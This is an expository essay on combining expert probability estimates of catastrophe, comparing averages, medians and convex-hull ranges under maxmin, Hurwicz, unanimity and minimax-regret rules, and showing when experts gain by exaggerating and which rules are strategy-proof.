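# Incentives for experts to exaggerate catastrophe probabilities when a panel's range guides the decision

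## Experts' probabilities, their range, and what a decision-maker does with it

Governments and companies often ask experts how likely a catastrophe is, such as a pandemic, a reactor accident or a large rise in global temperature, before deciding whether to pay for protection against it. The experts usually disagree. A decision-maker can combine their answers into one number, such as an average, or keep the whole range from lowest to highest. There are good arguments for keeping the range, but doing so gives the experts with the lowest and highest answers a great deal of influence. An expert who favors or opposes precaution may therefore gain by stating a more extreme probability than they believe.

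An expert's *credence* is the probability they actually assign to an event, and their *report* is the probability they state. Most of the literature on combining opinions treats the two as the same, which is harmless as long as no expert has a reason to report a probability other than their credence.

Honest experts can give very different probabilities for the same event. Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2010), in *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions*, describe an investor whose project will fail if the globe warms by 3 to 4 degrees within ten years. Earlier warmings happened under very different conditions, so nobody can take the probability directly from past frequencies, and experts disagree about the assumptions behind the statistical models that might be used instead.

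Suppose five experts on a panel put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 3% and 10%. The median is 1%. The mean is 2.92%, and the top expert contributes two percentage points of it. The decision-maker can pay 20 units for a precaution that removes the risk entirely. Without it, a catastrophe would cost 100 units. At a probability p, doing nothing has an expected cost of 100p, so the precaution is worth buying when p exceeds 20%, the *precaution threshold*. None of the five experts would buy it if they decided alone, using their own probability. The *decision weight* is the single probability of catastrophe on which the decision-maker in effect acts.

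### One number or a set

Averaging is the obvious way to combine five experts' probabilities into one, but there are others. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, applied the common formulas to reports of 0.3 and 0.8 and got results from 0.55 to 0.86. Part of that spread arises because some formulas calculate a different quantity, such as the 0.86 chance that at least one of two independent events happens. For two opinions about the same event, the plain average gives 0.55 and multiplying the odds (the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not) gives 0.63. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, known as geometric pooling, gives 0.57.

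Averaging is correct when one expert has the right model and nobody knows which, while multiplying odds is correct when the experts began with the same prior probability and then saw independent evidence. A decision-maker will rarely know which case applies to the panel. The choice can matter more when probabilities are small. For the five experts, geometric pooling gives about 1.1%, compared with a mean of 2.92%.

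The alternative is to keep all the opinions. A set of probability functions is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. The *convex hull* of the experts' opinions is the smallest convex set that contains them all. For a single event, the hull is the interval from the lowest report (the *lower bound*) to the highest (the *upper bound*), here 0.1% to 10%.

The philosopher Isaac Levi argued for including the values between the experts' probabilities, even though no expert holds them. In his view, each weighted average is a potential resolution of the dispute, and people who suspend judgment between two views should not rule out potential resolutions in advance. Critics answer that averaging can lose a judgment the experts share, such as that two events are independent. Suppose one expert gives each of two independent failures a probability of 10%, and another gives each 50%.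 They put the chance of both failures at 1% and 25%, which average to 13%. But two independent failures at the averaged probability of 30% would have a 9% chance of both occurring, so the averaged opinion links events that both experts consider unrelated. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024), a survey of the field, shows that a decision-maker can avoid this by keeping only the original opinions. The dispute does not affect the choice about precaution, because expected cost rises in a straight line with p. The best and worst cases therefore always lie at the ends of the interval, which are the same with or without the averages.

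*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities* (Stewart and Ojea Quintana, 2018) gives two main reasons for preferring the hull to an average. The first, taken from Levi, is that people who start a joint inquiry with different beliefs can reach a consensus by retreating to what they all accept and leaving the rest open. With probabilities, the common ground is what everyone rules out, and all five experts rule out a probability below 0.1% or above 10%. No expert on the panel holds the average, 2.92%, and no new evidence produced it, so it resembles the outcome of a vote or a bargain.

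Their second reason is that the order of averaging and updating on new evidence changes the average but not the hull. Suppose a warning sign appears that all five experts consider ten times as likely when the catastrophe is coming as when it is not. If the decision-maker averages the experts' probabilities first and then updates the average by Bayes' rule, it rises from 2.92% to 23.1%, and precaution is worth buying. If the experts update first and the decision-maker averages afterwards, the result is 18.2%, and precaution is not worth buying. The hull moves from 0.1–10% to 1.0–52.6% in either order.

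Geometric pooling also passes this test, but its result can depend on how finely the outcomes are divided. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, two forecasters both give a 50% chance of no rain, yet their geometric pool gives 52% once "rain" is split into light and heavy, because they disagree about which is more likely. Stewart and Ojea Quintana prove that hull pooling gives the same result whether the experts update before or after pooling, and that the group's range for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event. No standard average has both properties unless it simply adopts one expert's probabilities. Their follow-up, *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*, extends the result about order to several other ways of revising probabilities.

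Robert Nau pointed out about a closely related method that a set including every opinion can only grow as more experts join, whereas one would expect a larger panel to at least allow more precision. Stewart and Ojea Quintana reply that common ground naturally shrinks as more people have to share it, and that uncertainty should fall through inquiry, which pooling cannot replace. This is a good answer for a group seeking a shared starting point, but it is less convincing for an outsider who consults experts to learn something. By their own account, an outsider who treats opinions as evidence should account for the experts' differing reliability when updating, and the hull does not do that.

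### How much of the hull the theorems support

Economists have also arrived at sets of probabilities by starting from the Pareto condition, which requires the decision-maker to consider one option at least as good as another whenever every expert does. If everyone shares the same utilities and each expert has a single probability, a decision-maker who also wants a single probability must then use some weighted average of the experts' probabilities. Crès and colleagues asked what the condition implies for a more cautious decision-maker, who values each option by its worst expected utility over a set of probabilities.

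Their answer requires a somewhat stronger condition. If every expert values an option at least as highly as a given weighted average of their own valuations of other options, the decision-maker must also value it at least as highly as the same weighted average of the decision-maker's own valuations. The reasoning is that disagreement among the experts can only lower that average for a cautious person. Suppose two experts are each certain of a different state of the world, and there are two bets, one paying 1 only in the first state and the other paying 1 only in the second. Each expert values one bet at 1 and the other at 0, so the average is 0.5, the same as the value of a sure payment of 0.5. The decision-maker, who does not know which expert is right, takes the worst case for each bet separately, values both at 0, and prefers the sure payment.

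Crès and colleagues prove that this condition holds exactly when the decision-maker has a set of possible weightings of the experts and uses every average that those weightings produce. *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions* later reports that the ordinary Pareto condition is enough if the rule has to work for every possible panel and the value of an option may depend only on how the experts value it.

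The whole hull results from allowing every weighting, including those that put all the weight on one person. Crès and colleagues call this "a little extreme". If nine experts say 0.4 and one says 0.1, the hull runs from 0.1 to 0.4, the same as if nine had said 0.1 and one had said 0.4. A decision-maker can use a smaller set of weightings. For example, requiring each of the five experts to have at least a tenth of the weight narrows the range from 0.1–10% to 1.51–6.46%.

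A theorem by Eric Danan and colleagues shows that if society respects unanimous judgments wherever people's tastes agree, its probabilities must lie inside the hull of the individual beliefs, which is the set of all their weighted averages. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) builds on this theorem and adds the condition that where tastes agree and nobody considers an option at least as good as another, society should not consider it so either. It follows that for every combination of beliefs, taking one from each person, society must include at least one weighted average. That is demanding when people hold ranges of their own, but when each expert holds a single probability, there is only one combination, and a single average satisfies the condition. Under these theorems, a decision-maker may therefore use the whole hull but does not have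 to.

### Three ways to decide with a range

*Maxmin expected utility*, which Gilboa and Schmeidler axiomatized in 1989, is the rule of choosing the option with the highest worst-case expected utility over the set of probabilities. Precaution costs 20 whatever the probability. Doing nothing has a worst-case expected cost of 100 times the upper bound, which comes to 10 for the honest panel, so the decision-maker does nothing. In this choice, the decision weight under maxmin is the upper bound.

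The *Hurwicz rule*, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, sets the decision weight at α times the upper bound plus (1 − α) times the lower bound, where the decision-maker chooses α from 0 to 1. In the choice about precaution, α = 1 gives the same result as maxmin. With α = ½, the honest panel's range gives a decision weight of 5.05%.

Under the *unanimity rule*, the decision-maker leaves the status quo only if every probability in the set favours leaving it. In an example from Kurata and Nakamura, a reform yields 30 in a good state and −70 in a bad one, against 0 for the status quo, so the reform is at least as good only if the good state has a probability of 70% or more. One politician puts that probability at 60–80% and the other at 20–30%. The hull of these ranges, 20–80%, contains values on both sides of 70%, so under the unanimity rule the status quo stays. For precaution, the rule's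 effect depends on whether the precaution is already in place. Suppose precaution is worthwhile when the probability of catastrophe exceeds 20%. If the status quo is to do nothing, the decision-maker acts only when the lower bound is above 20%. If the precaution already exists, the decision-maker drops it only when the upper bound is below 20%.

### What a single report can change

Now suppose the expert with a credence of 10% is an *advocate*, an expert who will distort a report to get the decision they want. This advocate wants the precaution and reports r. The other four experts report their credences honestly.

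Under maxmin, the worst expected cost of doing nothing is 100r as long as r is the highest report. It reaches the cost of precaution at r = 20%, where the two options tie, and anything above that settles the matter. Under the mean, the advocate needs

(0.1% + 0.5% + 1% + 3% + r) / 5 = 20%,

which gives r = 95.4%. Under the median, no report works. Any r of 1% or more leaves the median at 1%, and a lower r can only pull it down. (The median is *strategy-proof* under suitable preferences, meaning that nobody ever gains by misstating their ideal outcome.)

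The advocate must therefore double an honest figure in the first case and multiply it by more than nine in the second. The difference is probably larger in practice than these multiples. When credences already run from 0.1% to 10%, a report slightly above 20% would look like one more pessimistic opinion, while a report of 95.4% would raise questions that the advocate could hardly answer.

### Paying for accuracy

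An obvious remedy is to reward experts for being right. A *proper scoring rule* is a reward, based on report and outcome, whose expected value is highest when the report equals the credence. The best-known example uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the report and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A low score is good, so the score works as a penalty. An expert with credence p who reports r expects a penalty of

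p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = r² − 2pr + p  
= (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only when r = p, so the expert minimizes the expected penalty by reporting honestly. For the expert with a credence of 10%, reporting 20%, the lie that works under maxmin, adds only 0.01 to the expected penalty, while reporting 95.4% adds about 0.73.

The proof assumes that somebody observes the outcome and applies the score, and that the expert has nothing else to gain from the report. But an advocate also has an *outside stake*, something to gain from the decision, and a forecast of catastrophe may never reach *resolution*, the point at which someone knows whether the event happened and can score the forecast.

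## Who gains by exaggerating under which decision rule

An advocate gains from a false report only if it changes the decision, and a decision requires a rule as well as a range. If the reports run from 5% to 60% and the precaution is justified above 20%, the range supports taking the precaution and refusing it equally well, so the range alone gives neither side an advantage.

Two panels show how the rules differ. The low panel is the one already described, with honest credences from 0.1% to 10%. The high panel has credences of 25%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, and each member would buy the precaution if deciding alone. The precaution still costs 20 and the catastrophe 100.

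### Maxmin and the highest report

Under maxmin, the advocate on the low panel needs only to report more than 20% to get action. A colleague who wants inaction cannot prevent this, because reporting zero instead of 0.1% moves only the lower bound. Only the expert with the highest credence can reduce the upper bound by understating, and only as far as the next-highest report. On the high panel, for example, if the expert at 60% reported zero, the upper bound would still be 50%.

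Some versions of the precautionary principle come close to this rule. The philosopher Hans Jonas wrote that prophecies of doom deserve more heed than prophecies of bliss, but Turner and Hartzell (2004) complain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that he did not say how much more. In *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020) interpret the principle as judging each policy by the opinion of the most pessimistic expert, which is maxmin.

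### When precaution has a catastrophe of its own

The advocate of inaction is helpless here only because the precaution is certain to cost 20. Neil Manson, whose argument Turner and Hartzell build on, objected that a precaution might itself lead to catastrophe. He was criticizing a version of the principle that demands precaution whenever a catastrophe is merely possible, and he compared it to Pascal's wager. Pascal recommended belief in God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment, but for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe for that reason.

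Suppose the precaution costs 20 and has a probability q of causing a different catastrophe that costs 100. Its worst expected cost is then 20 plus 100 times the highest report of q. If the advocate on the low panel reports a 30% chance of the original catastrophe, doing nothing has a worst expected cost of 30, and the decision-maker buys the precaution. But if an opponent reports that q is 15%, the precaution has a worst expected cost of 35, and the decision-maker does nothing. The advocate would then have to report more than 35% to get the precaution bought. If someone reports q above 80%, no report about the original catastrophe is high enough to do so.

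Debates about AI include a real dispute of this kind. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. On this view, people also die if development is delayed. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls such a position abhorrent under present circumstances. Others might fear that enforcing a ban would start a war.

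A decision-maker could ignore rival catastrophes that lack supporting evidence. But Turner and Hartzell point out that strictly requiring evidence for any threat makes the precautionary principle inapplicable to the uncertain cases it was meant for. If the decision-maker applied the same requirement to the original catastrophe, that might be excluded too.

### Unanimity and the lowest report

*Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues, 2020) attributes the unanimity rule to the economist Truman Bewley. When the status quo is inaction, the rule requires a lower bound above 20% to justify the precaution. The honest high panel meets this condition, with a lower bound of 25%. Suppose the expert with a credence of 25% wants inaction and reports 5%. The lower bound falls to 5% and the decision-maker does nothing, although the other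 four experts put the probability at 30% or more. A decision-maker who used the median or the mean would still buy the precaution, because the median stays at 40% and the mean falls only from 41% to 37%. Any of the five experts could block the precaution in this way, and a report of 19% would be enough. Experts who want the precaution cannot counter this by exaggerating upwards, because raising the top report from 60% to 100% leaves the lower bound at 5%.

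A low report is a veto only if disagreement leaves an existing policy of inaction in place. Bastianello and colleagues consider a decision-maker who follows the experts when they are unanimous and otherwise uses maxmin. Under that procedure, the report of 5% ends the agreement, but the decision-maker then relies on the highest report, 60%, and chooses precaution. The procedure comes from Gilboa, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Schmeidler, who derived it from two conditions. The final choice must respect every unanimous judgment, and a sure outcome must win against an uncertain option unless all the experts consider the uncertain option at least as good. Here the precaution is the sure outcome, so disagreement favors it.

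Making a ban the status quo gives the veto to experts who report high probabilities. Two proponents of the Wingspread statement, a 1998 formulation of the precautionary principle, wrote that those who want to carry out an activity should bear the burden of proving it safe, though Turner and Hartzell note that the statement itself does not imply this. Suppose a regulator bans an activity until it is shown to be safe, and lifts the ban only when every reported probability of catastrophe is below 20%. A panel whose honest estimates are all below 20% gets the ban lifted, but a single report of 21% keeps it in place, however many low reports there are. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) formally contrasts Bewley's rule, which requires every probability in the set to support an option, with "justifiable" preference, which requires only one. Precaution needs the support of every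 probability when inaction is the status quo, but of only one when a ban is in place.

Echenique and colleagues propose a still more conservative rule, under which a new option must be better in its worst case than the status quo is in its best. If the precaution's cost is certain, this rule gives the same result as unanimity. If the precaution might cause a catastrophe of its own, it becomes easier to block. Suppose the expert at 60% on the honest high panel gives the precaution a 6% chance of causing such a catastrophe, while the others put this at zero. By that expert's figures, the expected loss is 26 with the precaution and 60 without it, so the panel still favors precaution unanimously. But the stricter rule rejects the precaution, because its worst-case expected loss of 26 exceeds the best-case expected loss of 25 from doing nothing.

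### Weighing both bounds

Under the Hurwicz rule, raising the upper bound by one percentage point raises the decision weight by α points, and lowering the lower bound by one point reduces it by 1 − α points. Both sides therefore have a reason to exaggerate. With α = ½, the advocate on the low panel has to report more than 39.9%, about twice as much as under maxmin. If a colleague who wants inaction reports zero, the required report rises only to 40%, because the lower bound, though weighted equally, has almost no room to fall when honest probabilities are small.

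On the high panel, the low reporter has more room to understate the probability. Reporting 5% lowers the decision weight from 42.5% to 32.5%, still well above the threshold, and even reporting zero lowers it only to 30%. With α = ¼, reporting 5% lowers the weight from 33.75% to 18.75% and blocks the precaution.

A decision-maker who suspects that the high reports are inflated may choose a smaller α. On the low panel, α = ¼ raises the report the advocate needs to 79.7%, and below about 0.2 no report is enough. But an expert who expects such a discount has reason to exaggerate more. *Aggregation of experts' opinions and conditional consensus opinion* (Basili, 2018) quotes a 1971 warning from the statistician Leonard Savage that a decision-maker may learn which experts are pessimistic and temper those experts' judgments accordingly, but that if an expert suspects this, both may be on "the escalator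 of perdition".

### Minimax regret

Some planners prefer to minimize regret, which is how much worse an option turns out than the best option would have been. If the true probability p is above 20%, doing nothing is the mistake, and its regret is 100p − 20. This is largest at the upper bound U. If p is below 20%, the precaution is the mistake, and its regret is 20 − 100p, which is largest at the lower bound L. When the threshold lies inside the range, the precaution therefore has the smaller maximum regret if

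20 − 100L < 100U − 20, that is, if (L + U) / 2 > 20%.

The decision-maker buys the precaution when the midpoint of the range is above the threshold. This is the Hurwicz rule with α = ½, so the incentives are the same, and the advocate on the low panel again needs to report a probability above 39.9%. Dominitz and Manski (2025) derive this midpoint rule for a doctor choosing between surveillance and aggressive treatment in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*.

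If the decision-maker can buy part of the precaution, for example by protecting some sites and not others, exaggerations too small to change an all-or-nothing choice can still affect the decision. Dominitz and Manski note that the minimax-regret choice is then always a mixture when neither option is better across the whole range. If costs are proportional to the share of sites protected, the two maximum regrets are equal when that share is (U − 20%) / (U − L). On the low panel, an advocate who reports 30% gets a third of the sites protected, compared with none under an all-or-nothing choice. On the high panel, a report of 5% cuts the protected share from 100% to 73%, but would not change an all-or-nothing choice.

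Under a minimax rule, adding experts to the panel does not by itself reduce the influence of those with the lowest and highest estimates. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) proves that, under certain conditions, a minimax choice of n continuous variables depends on at most n + 1 scenarios. For a single variable, such as the share of sites to protect, that means at most two scenarios, which here are the lowest and highest estimates.

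Anderson and Zachary also show that people can manipulate minimax regret without misreporting any probability, by adding an option that nobody will choose. Suppose the range is 0.1–30%. Doing nothing has a maximum regret of 10 and the precaution has a maximum regret of 19.9, so the decision-maker does nothing. Someone then adds an insurance policy that costs 40 and pays 220 after a catastrophe. At a probability of 30%, the policy has an expected cost of only 4, which raises the maximum regret of doing nothing to 26. The maximum regret is still 19.9 for the precaution and is nearly 40 for the policy, so the decision-maker now buys the precaution. The midpoint formula therefore holds only when doing nothing and the precaution are the only options. This could matter in practice because Britain's National Grid has used minimax regret in its yearly choice of network projects.

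### Does a wide range favor precaution?

The history of industry lobbying suggests that a wide range can help opponents of precaution, although maxmin makes it look as if it always helps supporters. *Manufacturing Doubt* (Bramoullé and Orset, 2015) describes how tobacco companies paid for favorable research and publicized it, and how a leaked 1998 memo of the American Petroleum Institute proposed similar methods for climate change. The memo's aims included building relationships with scientists whose research supported the institute's position. Project Syndicate's *Manufacturing Scientific Uncertainty* reports that in 2002 the political consultant Frank Luntz told clients that "the scientific debate remains open" and that public views on global warming would change if people came to believe the science was settled.

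Under the unanimity rule with inaction as the status quo, an industry opposed to precaution can block action by finding one scientist who gives a very low probability, which would achieve nothing under maxmin. The scientist can be sincere, because the industry can recruit someone who already disagrees instead of persuading a panel member to lie. Under maxmin, an advocate of precaution can likewise recruit a sincere pessimist.

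The campaigns do not prove that governments followed anything like a unanimity rule, because doubt can also work by lowering a single probability. In Bramoullé and Orset's model, citizens treat industry reports as ordinary scientific evidence, and the government acts on what citizens believe. If a study gives the right answer two times in three, each reassuring report halves the odds that citizens assign to harm. Starting from 50%, two reports lower the probability to 20%, and a third lowers it to 11%. As scientists become more convinced of the harm, the industry at first spends more on reassurance, but it stops abruptly when changing people's minds becomes too expensive. A unanimity rule would remove that limit, since one dissenter would block regulation whether the other experts said 30% or 99%.

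The Paris School of Economics describes a model in which an industry discourages policymakers from legislating by making them less certain how biased an environmental group is, without changing the bias they expect on average. The parallel with expert panels is imperfect because the uncertainty is about the group rather than the hazard, but in the model greater uncertainty alone can delay legislation.

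The 1992 Rio Declaration addressed this tactic by stating that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. That wording prevents a low report from blocking action by itself, but it does not let the highest report decide. Turner and Hartzell observe that a government can comply while doing nothing, as long as it does not cite uncertainty as its reason. A wide range can therefore favor either precaution or delay, depending on the decision rule and the policy already in place. The table assumes that the cost of the precaution is certain and that it must be adopted in full or not at all.

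| Rule | Bound that matters | Who gains by exaggerating | What the other side can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | Upper | Advocates of precaution, with one high report | Nothing with low reports; if precaution carries a risk of its own, exaggerate that risk |
| Unanimity, with inaction as the status quo | Lower | Advocates of inaction, with one low report | Nothing with high reports; try to change the status quo |
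| Unanimity, with precaution as the status quo | Upper | Advocates of precaution, with one high report | Nothing with low reports; try to change the status quo |
| Hurwicz | Both, weighted by α and 1 − α | Either side; advocates of precaution have more room when honest probabilities are small | Move the opposite bound, as far as 0% or 100% allows |
| Minimax regret | Both, equally | The same as Hurwicz with α = ½ | Move the opposite bound, or add an option that changes the regrets |

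## What it means for a median, a minimum or a maximum to be strategy-proof

In *One Vote, One Value*, the statistician Francis Galton (1907) made the classic case for the median. He considered a jury assessing damages and a council choosing a sum of money, where each member ought to have equal authority. He complained that an average gives voting power to "cranks" "in proportion to their crankiness". Karl Pearson, who quotes the remark in *Statistical Investigations*, a chapter of a biography of Galton, agreed that the median was the right choice. Most members consider any figure above the median too high and any figure below it too low. In a follow-up letter, Galton (1907) wrote that a majority of the voters condemns in advance every estimate except the median.

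Galton took the median of about 800 people's estimates of the weight of an ox at an English agricultural fair. The ox weighed 1,198 pounds, and the median estimate was 1,207, according to Dietrich and List (2026) in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*. An extra zero or two on one person's card would hardly have changed the median, whereas a single estimate of a million pounds would have added more than 1,200 pounds to the average. For careful measurements, however, *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* notes that the median has a larger probable error than the mean.

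Galton's cranks sincerely believed their extreme figures. But a sensible juror who wants higher damages can raise the average just as much as a crank would by naming the same high figure.

### Why nobody gains by misstating an ideal

Economists study this problem by asking what each person wants the group's figure to be. A person's preference is *single-peaked* if they have one ideal figure and like other figures less the further they are from it in either direction. The preference need not be symmetric, so a juror whose ideal is 50,000 dollars may prefer 80,000 to 40,000.

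Suppose an odd number of people each report their ideal figure, and the group adopts the median, m. Someone whose ideal is below m can report any figure up to m without changing the median. Reporting a figure above m either leaves the median unchanged or moves it further from that person's ideal. The same argument applies in reverse to someone whose ideal is above m, and someone whose ideal is exactly m already has the result they want. The median is therefore strategy-proof, so nobody has to guess what the others will report.

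Few voting rules are strategy-proof. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if people may have any preferences over three or more outcomes, the only strategy-proof rule is to let one person decide. Other rules can be strategy-proof when preferences are single-peaked. *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark, 2011) credits the economist Duncan Black with showing in 1948 that the median ideal also wins under pairwise majority voting. This result makes Galton's argument about majorities precise.

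### Moulin's phantom votes

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, identified every rule of this kind. Suppose a rule uses only the reported ideals r₁ to rₙ and treats all n people alike. It is strategy-proof for single-peaked preferences exactly when there are n + 1 fixed numbers, a₀ ≤ … ≤ aₙ, such that the result is always

median(r₁, …, rₙ, a₀, …, aₙ).

Later writers call the fixed numbers *phantom votes*, because they enter the median as if absent members had cast them. A rule is efficient here if its result never falls outside the range of the ideals. If the rule must also be efficient, then for probabilities a₀ is 0% and aₙ is 100%. These two cancel in the median, leaving n − 1 phantom votes.

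The phantom vote aₖ is the rule's result when k people report 100% and everyone else reports 0%. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, explain why these results determine the result for every other set of reports. Under a strategy-proof rule, a person whose report is below the result could report 0% instead without changing it. If reporting 0% lowered the result, someone whose ideal result matched the original report would gain by understating it, given a suitable single-peaked preference. Likewise, anyone whose report is above the result could report 100% without changing it.

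With five experts, an efficient rule needs four phantom votes. The table shows four ways to set those votes, applied to the low panel's reports of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 3% and 10%.

| Rule | Phantom votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0.1% |
| Median | 0%, 0%, 100%, 100% | 1% |
| Maximum | 100%, 100%, 100%, 100% | 10% |
| Uniform median | 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% | 10% |

The uniform median spreads its phantom votes evenly. When everyone reports either 0% or 100%, it returns the share who reported 100%, and Jennings and colleagues prove that it is the only strategy-proof rule with this property. On a panel whose reports are all below 20%, it returns the highest one, so it is not always the compromise it appears to be.

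The minimum and the maximum are therefore strategy-proof too. Under the maximum, an expert who honestly reports an ideal gets either that ideal or a higher figure that someone else reported. In the second case the expert would like to lower the result but cannot, and exaggerating could only raise it further. Dietrich and List point out in their 2026 paper that every quantile, from the lowest report to the highest, is strategy-proof.

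The midpoint between the lowest and highest reports is not strategy-proof, as Klaus and Protopapas (2020) observe in *On strategy-proofness and single-peakedness*. On the low panel the midpoint is 5.05%. If the top expert's ideal is 10%, reporting 19.9% moves the midpoint to exactly 10%. The same is true of the Hurwicz rule whenever α is strictly between 0 and 1, so experts can manipulate a compromise between the minimum and maximum even though each is strategy-proof on its own. With α = ¼, for example, the top expert gets a decision weight of 10% by reporting 39.7%.

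The minimum and maximum are strategy-proof too, so a decision-maker needs some other reason to prefer the median. Two such reasons are Galton's concern about outliers and a condition that Dietrich and List call pairwise neutrality. Under this condition, when a group splits into two camps, the result should depend on who is in each camp and not on which figure each camp supports. The median follows the larger camp, while the maximum follows the camp with the higher figure even if it has only one member.

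### Rules that return a range

A decision-maker who keeps the whole range adopts an interval instead of a single figure, so defining strategy-proofness requires saying when an expert considers one interval better than another. Klaus and Protopapas use the example of a public parking zone. Drivers know that they will find a space somewhere in the zone, but not where, so they look at the best and worst places they might end up. Formally, an expert has a single-peaked preference over points and considers interval X at least as good as interval Y when X's best point is at least as good as Y's best point and X's worst point is at least as good as Y's worst point. If X has the better best point and Y the better worst point, the expert does not rank them.

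Klaus and Protopapas call a rule strategy-proof if an expert who reports honestly always gets an interval at least as good, in this sense, as any they could get by lying. They prove that a rule using only the ideals is strategy-proof exactly when each end of its interval is a generalized median and no phantom vote for the lower end is above the corresponding one for the upper end. Their general version also lets phantom votes depend on who reported what, so some experts can have more influence than others.

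The rule that returns everything from the lowest report to the highest belongs to this class. With five experts, each end of the interval uses six phantom votes. The lower end has five at 0% and one at 100%, and the upper end has one at 0% and five at 100%. Honesty is best under this rule because an honest report puts the expert's ideal inside the interval, so the best point for that expert cannot improve, and no other report improves the worst point. A more extreme report can only widen the interval. A more moderate report from the expert with the lowest or highest ideal may shrink the interval, but only by excluding that ideal. The opposite end, which is the worst point for that expert, stays where it was.

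With the full range, groups cannot gain by misreporting either. A group could benefit only if each member's ideal stayed inside the new interval. Everyone outside the group reported honestly, so their ideals would be inside it too. The new interval would therefore contain the old one, and its worst point for each member would be no better than before. Klaus and Protopapas show that some rules in their class do allow one expert to help another without becoming worse off, for instance when the interval runs from the lowest ideal to the second lowest.

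These results cover optimists who care only about the best point and pessimists who care only about the worst, but not an expert who cares about the midpoint of the range, like the one who reported 19.9%. Under minimax regret, the choice about precaution depends on the midpoint, so an expert who cares about that choice has a reason to care about the midpoint.

### Several events at once

A catastrophe can have several causes, and a panel may have to give a probability for each. In *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2023) ask whether any rule for combining whole probability functions is safe from manipulation. They define an expert as able to manipulate the group's probability for an event if the expert can move it towards their own probability by reporting a false probability function while the others' reports stay the same. This definition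 covers only the opportunity to manipulate and does not depend on what experts want.

The theorem combines strategy-proofness with two mild conditions. If all the experts have the same probability function, the group must adopt it, and no expert may be a dictator who always determines the result. No rule meets both conditions and prevents all manipulation, unless the only question is whether one event happens. Any two of the three requirements are compatible. Letting one expert decide prevents manipulation and respects consensus. Adopting a fixed probability function whatever anyone reports prevents manipulation without a dictator. Averaging respects consensus without a dictator.

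The proof first shows that, if manipulation is impossible, the group's probability for an event can depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event. Suppose it changed when one expert altered only their probabilities for other events. The expert's own probability for the event would be the same in both cases, so in at least one case they could move the group's probability towards it by submitting the other report. The proof then shows that the group's probability must stay the same when an expert who disagreed with it comes to accept it. If it changed, an expert who sincerely held the original group probability could restore it by falsely reporting the earlier, dissenting probability.

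When the group's figure for each event depends only on reports about that event, a rule that respects consensus must also give zero probability to anything all the experts consider impossible. Earlier theorems by Aczél and Wagner and by McConway show that the only rules left are weighted averages with fixed weights. But an average usually changes when an expert changes their report to match the group's figure. If two equally weighted experts report 10% and 20%, the average is 15%. If the first expert then reports 15%, the average rises to 17.5%. The only way to prevent this is to make one expert a dictator by giving them all the weight.

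The theorem does not apply to the median when there is only a single event and its negation. If an odd-sized panel's median probability of catastrophe is 1%, its median probability of no catastrophe is 99%, so the two add up to 100%. With more events, the medians may not add up as probabilities should. Suppose three experts consider two causes of catastrophe that cannot both occur.

| | Cause A | Cause B | Either cause |
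|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Expert 2 | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Expert 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Median | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Mean | 1.67% | 1.67% | 3.33% |

Each expert's probabilities are coherent, but the medians put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% and the chance of each of its only possible causes, A and B, at zero. A decision-maker who relied on the medians might fund a general shelter but spend nothing on preventing A or B. The means are coherent, but experts can easily manipulate them.

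Dietrich and List describe a partial solution, which is to take medians only for some basic events, assume that these are independent, and calculate all other probabilities from them. This makes the group's probabilities for the basic events strategy-proof, but not the probabilities calculated from them. Suppose a catastrophe requires both a valve and its backup to fail. Three experts put the chance of valve failure at 10%, 50% and 20%, and of backup failure at 50%, 10% and 20%. Both medians are 20%, so the group's probability of catastrophe is 4%. The first expert's own probability is 5%, and that expert can move the group's to 5% by reporting 25% for valve failure instead of 10%.

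Keeping the range is another way to avoid the theorem, which applies only when the group adopts a single probability function. Dietrich and List do not apply their test to sets, but it extends naturally if we say that an expert manipulates a bound by misreporting to move it towards the expert's own probability. If an honest expert disagrees with the hull's lower bound for some event, the expert's own probability is higher and someone else reported the lowest one. A false report could then lower the bound further but could not raise it. The reverse holds for the upper bound, so neither bound can be manipulated for any event.

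The hull also respects consensus and has no dictator. Unlike the medians, every function in it is coherent, because it is a weighted average of coherent functions. In the two-cause example, the range is 0–5% for each cause and 0–5% for either, but no function in the set gives 5% to both causes. The decision-maker loses this protection if they turn the range into a single decision weight that depends on both bounds, as the Hurwicz rule does.

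### Severity scales

Many catastrophe forecasts concern one ordered scale, such as earthquake magnitude or the explosivity of a volcanic eruption. Laraki and Varloot (2021), in *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*, show that a panel can then combine experts' whole probability distributions without letting experts manipulate the probability of crossing any threshold. They had in mind events so distant or disastrous that paying experts for accuracy is not feasible.

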